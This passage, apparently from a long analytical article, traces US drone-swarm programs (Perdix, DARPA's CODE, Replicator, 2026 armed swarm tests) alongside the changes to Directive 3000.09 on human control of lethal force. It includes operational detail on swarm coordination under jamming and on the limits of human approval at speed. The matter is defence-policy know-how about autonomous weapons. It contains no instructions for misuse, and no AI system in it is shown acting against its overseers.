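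Air Force Magazine reported Roper's reason for keeping people involved, which Defense One omitted. He said machines have great difficulty making strategic choices, especially in situations not covered by the data their designers used to build them. He would need people "to help it make choices about a thing it hasn't seen before". This practical argument would weaken if machines got better at handling unfamiliar situations. It also helps explain why, in Perdix, a person chose the mission and the software did the routine work of dividing it up.

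Defense News concentrated on cost. Roper compared expendable drones to the paper plates people take on a picnic instead of good china. Defense News was the only one of the four outlets to quote outside experts. Michael Blades, an analyst at Frost & Sullivan, expected the big hurdles to be datalinks and cybersecurity, and Roper acknowledged that these could be a challenge. Both are essential to human control, because an operator needs a working link that an enemy hasn't taken over to change a play in flight.

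Without this material, Defense One's article made Perdix seem closer to an autonomous weapon than it was. The article compared Roper to Dr. Strangelove and described future drones and missiles that would learn together in real time "to take out targets". It then offered Perdix as the example. The Perdix drones that flew at China Lake were unarmed and ran preset plays, and self-teaching software was only a possibility for the next version.

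Roper had raised a serious worry about autonomy at Defense One's Tech Summit in 2016. Breaking Defense's *Robots, Techies, & Troops* quoted him as saying it was "scary" that nothing would stop machines' reaction times from becoming too fast for people to keep up with. A whole level of warfare would then take place "before people even understand what's happening". According to Breaking Defense, the United States would insist on human control of lethal weapons even if that slowed its response, but other countries might not.

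This worry is about the speed that Roper admired in Perdix. He told CBS that the drones had divided up the road "faster than a human would sort it out". That speed is harmless on a surveillance flight, because a person has already chosen the mission. But when drones are deciding whether to fire, waiting for a person to approve gives up some of the advantage of speed, and an enemy that doesn't wait puts pressure on everyone else to stop waiting too.

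### Control over the use of force

Perdix had no weapon, so nobody at China Lake had to decide whether to shoot, and the test did not involve Directive 3000.09's rules on selecting targets. Scharre had suggested dividing command of a swarm among three people, with one monitoring the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force, a role the Perdix test did not require.

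The lower-level decisions would also matter much more if the drones were armed. An operator surveying a field doesn't need to know which drone covers which corner, but whoever is responsible for an attack needs to know what each drone will hit, when, and who will be nearby. A play leaves much of that to the software.

Approving every strike separately would give the operator that knowledge, but it takes time. If 100 armed drones each found a target and the operator spent ten seconds checking each one, the checks would take nearly 17 minutes of a 20-minute flight. A single approval for all 100 would be much quicker, but the operator would have examined almost nothing.

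Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the chair of a 2016 UN expert meeting, who wrote that with swarms of autonomous weapons it would be "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained". They don't think a loss of control is inevitable, but they conclude that people must increasingly control the group because nobody can direct each robot in a swarm. A person can do this by choosing the target, as a Ukrainian officer describes in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, but the Perdix test didn't involve choosing a target.

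Another demonstration in the same *60 Minutes* broadcast did involve a decision about force. Robots searched for the program's correspondent at a Marine base in Virginia, while a naval officer on a missile boat in the Potomac supervised. The robots aimed the boat's weapon, but firing it required the officer's permission. With only one target and one approval, the demonstration didn't address the difficulty of human control at a larger scale. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the program that only humans would make life-or-death decisions, a stricter rule than the directive's text.

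An unarmed swarm can still contribute to a killing because, as Verbruggen points out, its information can lead to a deadly engagement. CBS imagined Perdix drones searching several roads for fleeing terrorists. If the drones picked out the wrong truck, a person might still have to approve the strike, but people tend to trust machines too much, especially in combat. To measure that risk, the SCO would have needed to test how often the drones misidentified things and how often operators caught the mistakes.

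Verbruggen also found that the few outdoor swarm demonstrations had simplified the problem, for instance by assuming good communications. No account of the China Lake test mentions anyone trying to jam the drones' radios.

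## Swarms under jamming, and what followed, 2018 to 2026

DARPA built its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program around jamming. In November 2018 the agency announced that drones running CODE software had completed missions at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona without GPS and with little or no radio contact. Defense One's *The US Military's Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* covered the announcement that week and reported that six live and 24 virtual drones went on a strike mission together. The drones had to find and hit targets while dealing with unexpected obstacles and defending aircraft.

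The numbers match DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), except that DARPA wrote "up to" six live and 24 virtual aircraft. At its largest, four-fifths of the group was simulated. The air defenses around the targets were also simulated, and the live drones stood in for strike aircraft. Defense One mentioned the virtual drones but not the simulated defenses.

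The article's phrase "heavy electronic attack" also goes further than the release, in which DARPA wrote that the drones lost communications and GPS "for extended periods" but did not explain how. A test team can cause such losses by broadcasting interference or by cutting off the drones' access to their radios and GPS receivers. Both methods test how well the software plans without communications and GPS, but only interference tests the radios. The Yuma results are therefore better evidence about the planning software than about the drones' ability to get a signal through jamming.

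### How short bursts keep a group together

Defense One credited years of Pentagon work on using machine learning to find small gaps in a jammed radio spectrum, "little windows" long enough for a burst of essential data, and presented Yuma as a demonstration of this. DARPA's release doesn't mention a search for gaps. It describes drones that needed few messages because they planned on board and shared what they sensed over a low-bandwidth link, a method that works well alongside finding gaps.

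Drones can cooperate while exchanging very little data if each one already has the mission plan and runs the same software. Each can then predict most of what the others will do, so they only need to send each other changes, such as a new threat, a lost drone or a target that one of them has claimed.

DARPA's releases don't give message sizes, but a hypothetical example shows the scale. If 30 drones each send a 100-byte update on their position, task and latest finding, the updates total 24,000 bits. A poor link carrying 10,000 bits a second would transmit them all in 2.4 seconds. Sending these updates once a minute would keep the group roughly in agreement, with each drone acting on information up to a minute old.

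If a new target appears in the silence between bursts, two drones may claim it, and both may attack before the next burst reveals the conflict. Such duplication wastes some battery power on a surveillance flight and a weapon on a strike.

If no burst gets through, the drones follow the plan they already have. According to DARPA, they "retained mission plan intent" and carried on without live human direction. Older drones also kept flying after losing contact, but they reverted to their last programmed mission. DARPA (2019) described the advance as the teams' ability to keep adapting together to new targets and threats.

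CODE's final demonstration took place at Yuma in February 2019. Six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew with as many as 14 virtual aircraft, while the test team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures over four runs. One operator could command several aircraft, whereas the usual procedures required at least one operator per aircraft. An Air Force adviser said CODE used "play-based tactics", the same idea as the SCO's plays for Perdix. Scott Wierzbanowski, who ran the program, told Air Force Magazine that the operator supplies the commander's intent and the system works out what it can do to carry that out.

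The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA planned to use. A plane ten times as fast would travel ten times as far during the same radio silence, so its information about the others would go out of date much sooner. Neither DARPA release reports how many targets the drones found, missed or attacked twice.

### Enough for an order, too little for a picture

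Defense One raised a problem that DARPA's announcement did not. A jammed drone might still receive a commander's order, but Defense One found it "hard to imagine" that the drone could send back enough information for the commander to make an informed choice. The link would therefore help the military meet its policy on human control "but only minimally".

On the imaginary link above, a 100-byte order to attack takes less than a tenth of a second to send. A 100-kilobyte photograph of the target takes 80 seconds, even if every other drone stays silent. A minute of modest video, at a million bits a second, takes an hour and 40 minutes. A commander could approve a strike almost instantly but would wait much longer to see what the drone saw.

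If the target is a radar site that analysts studied before the mission, the commander already has most of the information and needs only a brief confirmation. The drone could also crop its photograph to a 5-kilobyte image of one truck, which would get through in four seconds but leave out the surroundings, including any civilians nearby. Sending a label such as "missile launcher" would be faster still, but the commander would be approving the software's judgment without being able to check it.

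These solutions are less useful for CODE's purpose. DARPA wanted CODE for attacks on highly mobile targets, and the Yuma drones had to engage some targets that appeared without warning, which nobody can study in advance. The article's argument is therefore strong for the targets against which CODE was most needed, though it is weak for fixed ones.

### Did policy require a human on the loop?

The Defense Department's standard that week was "appropriate levels of human judgment", set by the 2012 text of Directive 3000.09, which was still in force with only administrative changes from May 2017. The directive did not contain the rule that the article attributed to department policy, that a human operator be at least "on-the-loop" for decisions about taking human life.

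The directive required more than supervision for semi-autonomous weapons, which was stricter than Defense One suggested. It was looser for other weapons, since senior officials could approve one that nobody supervised. According to a congressional report that Human Rights Watch (2023) cited, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through that approval process by 2019.

If an armed CODE drone lost its link and then found a launcher nobody knew about, the 2012 text would have barred it, as a semi-autonomous weapon, from attacking the launcher unless an operator had already selected a group that included it. To attack it otherwise, the drone would have needed senior approval as an autonomous weapon. Defense One was right that CODE strained the policy, but the article didn't mention the rule that caused the strain, which was the one about lost communications.

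### What became of CODE and Perdix

DARPA handed CODE to the Naval Air Systems Command in 2019. The command had already set up a library of the algorithms and a laboratory, and it offered both to the other services. Wierzbanowski also ran Gremlins, the program for recovering drones in midair, and wanted to combine the two, but he told Air Force Magazine that the interest he had found had not led to funding. The Navy center that was to support CODE is still working on swarms. In the U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025), the center presented software that runs thousands of simulations to choose which drones and sensors to send on a mission, but the announcement doesn't mention CODE.

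In 2016 the SCO planned to pass Perdix to the Air Force by the end of September 2017, according to Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors. Adams (2016) reported in *Pentagon's SCO Experiments With Autonomous Tech For Air Force, Marine Corps* that the office also hoped to hand technology to the Marines. Neither service appears to have announced taking over Perdix, and there is no public sign that companies built the planned 1,000 drones.

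Roper became the Air Force's head of acquisition in February 2018, which put him in a good position to adopt Perdix. A year later, he was still asking such basic questions as how to test and certify a swarm, whether it counts as a weapon system, and who owns it. The Air Force would have had to answer at least some of these questions if it had made Perdix a regular program. This evidence is circumstantial, and a quiet transfer is possible because almost everything in the SCO was classified, as Roper later told CSIS.

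Roper gave that interview in November 2024, and it shows that he thought Avatar, the SCO's plan for one crewed jet to command several uncrewed ones, had lasted. The Air Force was by then developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed planes that would fly with its fighters. Roper and his interviewer, Gregory Allen, traced them back to Avatar and did not mention Perdix. The SCO had first called Avatar "Skyborg", until its public affairs staff objected. At the Air Force, Roper revived the name for a research program on the software that would fly such aircraft.

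Perdix and the newer planes share some ideas, such as making aircraft cheap enough to lose and having one person direct a team of them. Skyborg also addressed a question Roper raised in 2019, whether swarming software should belong to a particular aircraft or plug into many kinds. He told CSIS that the Air Force had wisely kept the software separate. But these ideas were common to several programs, so the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone reused Perdix's software or design.

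The new planes are much more expensive than Perdix. Allen estimated that each would cost $25 million to $30 million, based on the Air Force secretary's testimony that one might cost a third as much as an F-35. An earlier Air Force program for expendable aircraft had aimed for $3 million. Roper warned against building drones that are too expensive to lose but not good enough to change a battle.

### A decision cycle too small for a person

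Air Force officers call the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting the OODA loop. While explaining Avatar to CSIS, Roper predicted that the loop would one day become too fast for any person to take part in. He thought the military should accept this and design its aircraft accordingly. In the same interview, he described future air combat as decentralized, with no single person watching a radar screen, identifying a threat and deciding to fire. He said there would be scrutiny of whether people would have "accountability over those lethal decisions."

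In the same interview, during a discussion of whether the Air Force would still need pilots, he also said that AI would be "very dupable" and that a human in the loop would have a place "at least for the next chapter of history". The two statements don't contradict each other, because they concern different periods. But they are in tension, because an enemy who can fool a very fast system can make it commit many errors before anyone notices.

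His reason for keeping people involved had shifted slightly since 2017, from the trouble machines have with unfamiliar situations, which he stressed then, to the risk that an enemy will deceive them. Deception is a more lasting problem because an enemy will keep inventing new tricks as the machines improve. But a person can guard against it only with some source of information other than the deceived machine. Defense One had identified the same difficulty with CODE's thin link.

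### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within two years. It missed that target. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defense official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). DefenseScoop (2025) heard similar figures from several current and former officials. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified.

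T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, was more positive. He said the team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Both descriptions can be accurate, but the original goal was to field the drones, not just to put them on contract.

The count also doesn't show how many of the drones could work as a swarm. The Pentagon bought software to help them do so. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) announced a second batch of purchases that included programs to make the other Replicator systems more autonomous and resilient.

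The program's counter-drone phase has since gone to a new joint task force, which made its first purchase in January 2026, and the rest has moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The group's budget was $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $55 billion for 2027, about 244 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

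Defense One has followed the reorganization. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed systems. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, covered Hegseth's September proposal for the command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. Congress would have to authorize the command.

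### The directive after 2012

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. Its own announcement, Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core as unchanged, and the Department of Defense kept the same standard of human judgment. Several of the working rules did change:

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule |
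| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending manned bases, or manned vehicles from on board | Also those defending bases and crewed vehicles from elsewhere on a network, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Targets for those exempt weapons | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| Military officer who must approve other weapons | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |

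The 2023 text drops the rule on lost communications, but a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would still need approval. A weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets. The text also closes a possible loophole by specifying that a general type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group" that an operator can select in advance.

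The wider exemption for defense matters more because it would probably cover a gun on an escort boat like those on the James River, which the 2012 wording did not. Such a boat could choose its own targets without senior approval, as long as an operator supervised it and it fired only at equipment to stop an attack too fast or too large for people to handle.

Human Rights Watch called the January 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. Some officials now think it is outdated, for other reasons. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the directive, still the version under discussion, "absolutely needs updating". He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and said policy should allow for different levels of risk. In July, the Arms Control Association's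 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported action in Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favored updating the existing definitions.

### Recent swarm tests

On 8 January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, flew four small drones, some carrying plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first armed drone swarm on American soil. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that one operator commanded the drones and that a "leader" drone guided the other three to their targets. An official would not say whether the test used AI.

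The test used live explosives, which Perdix lacked, but it involved only four drones, compared with 103 for Perdix. It also relied on a leader, a weakness that Roper's team had designed Perdix to avoid. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run the event, said it was still unclear how people would manage hundreds of drones.

Defense One also reported on a Navy exercise in the fall of 2025 in which drones sank a retired frigate, the USS Simpson. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), aerial and surface drones launched from one ship while people at command centers on shore coordinated the attack. The journal called this an "autonomous swarm" but didn't show that the drones divided up the work themselves. If the people on shore assigned the work, the attack would not meet the usual definition of a swarm.

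US Africa Command's CURTAIN CALL system has the clearest rule for human control. Army Recognition reported that sensors look for hostile drones and alert an operator, who must approve the launch of a defensive swarm. The report does not describe a second approval before the drones intercept anything, so one decision may cover the whole swarm.

Other tests have gone further in letting software find targets. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that American, British and Australian soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in English woodland without human help. Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may pick out targets as long as a person decides whether to attack them.
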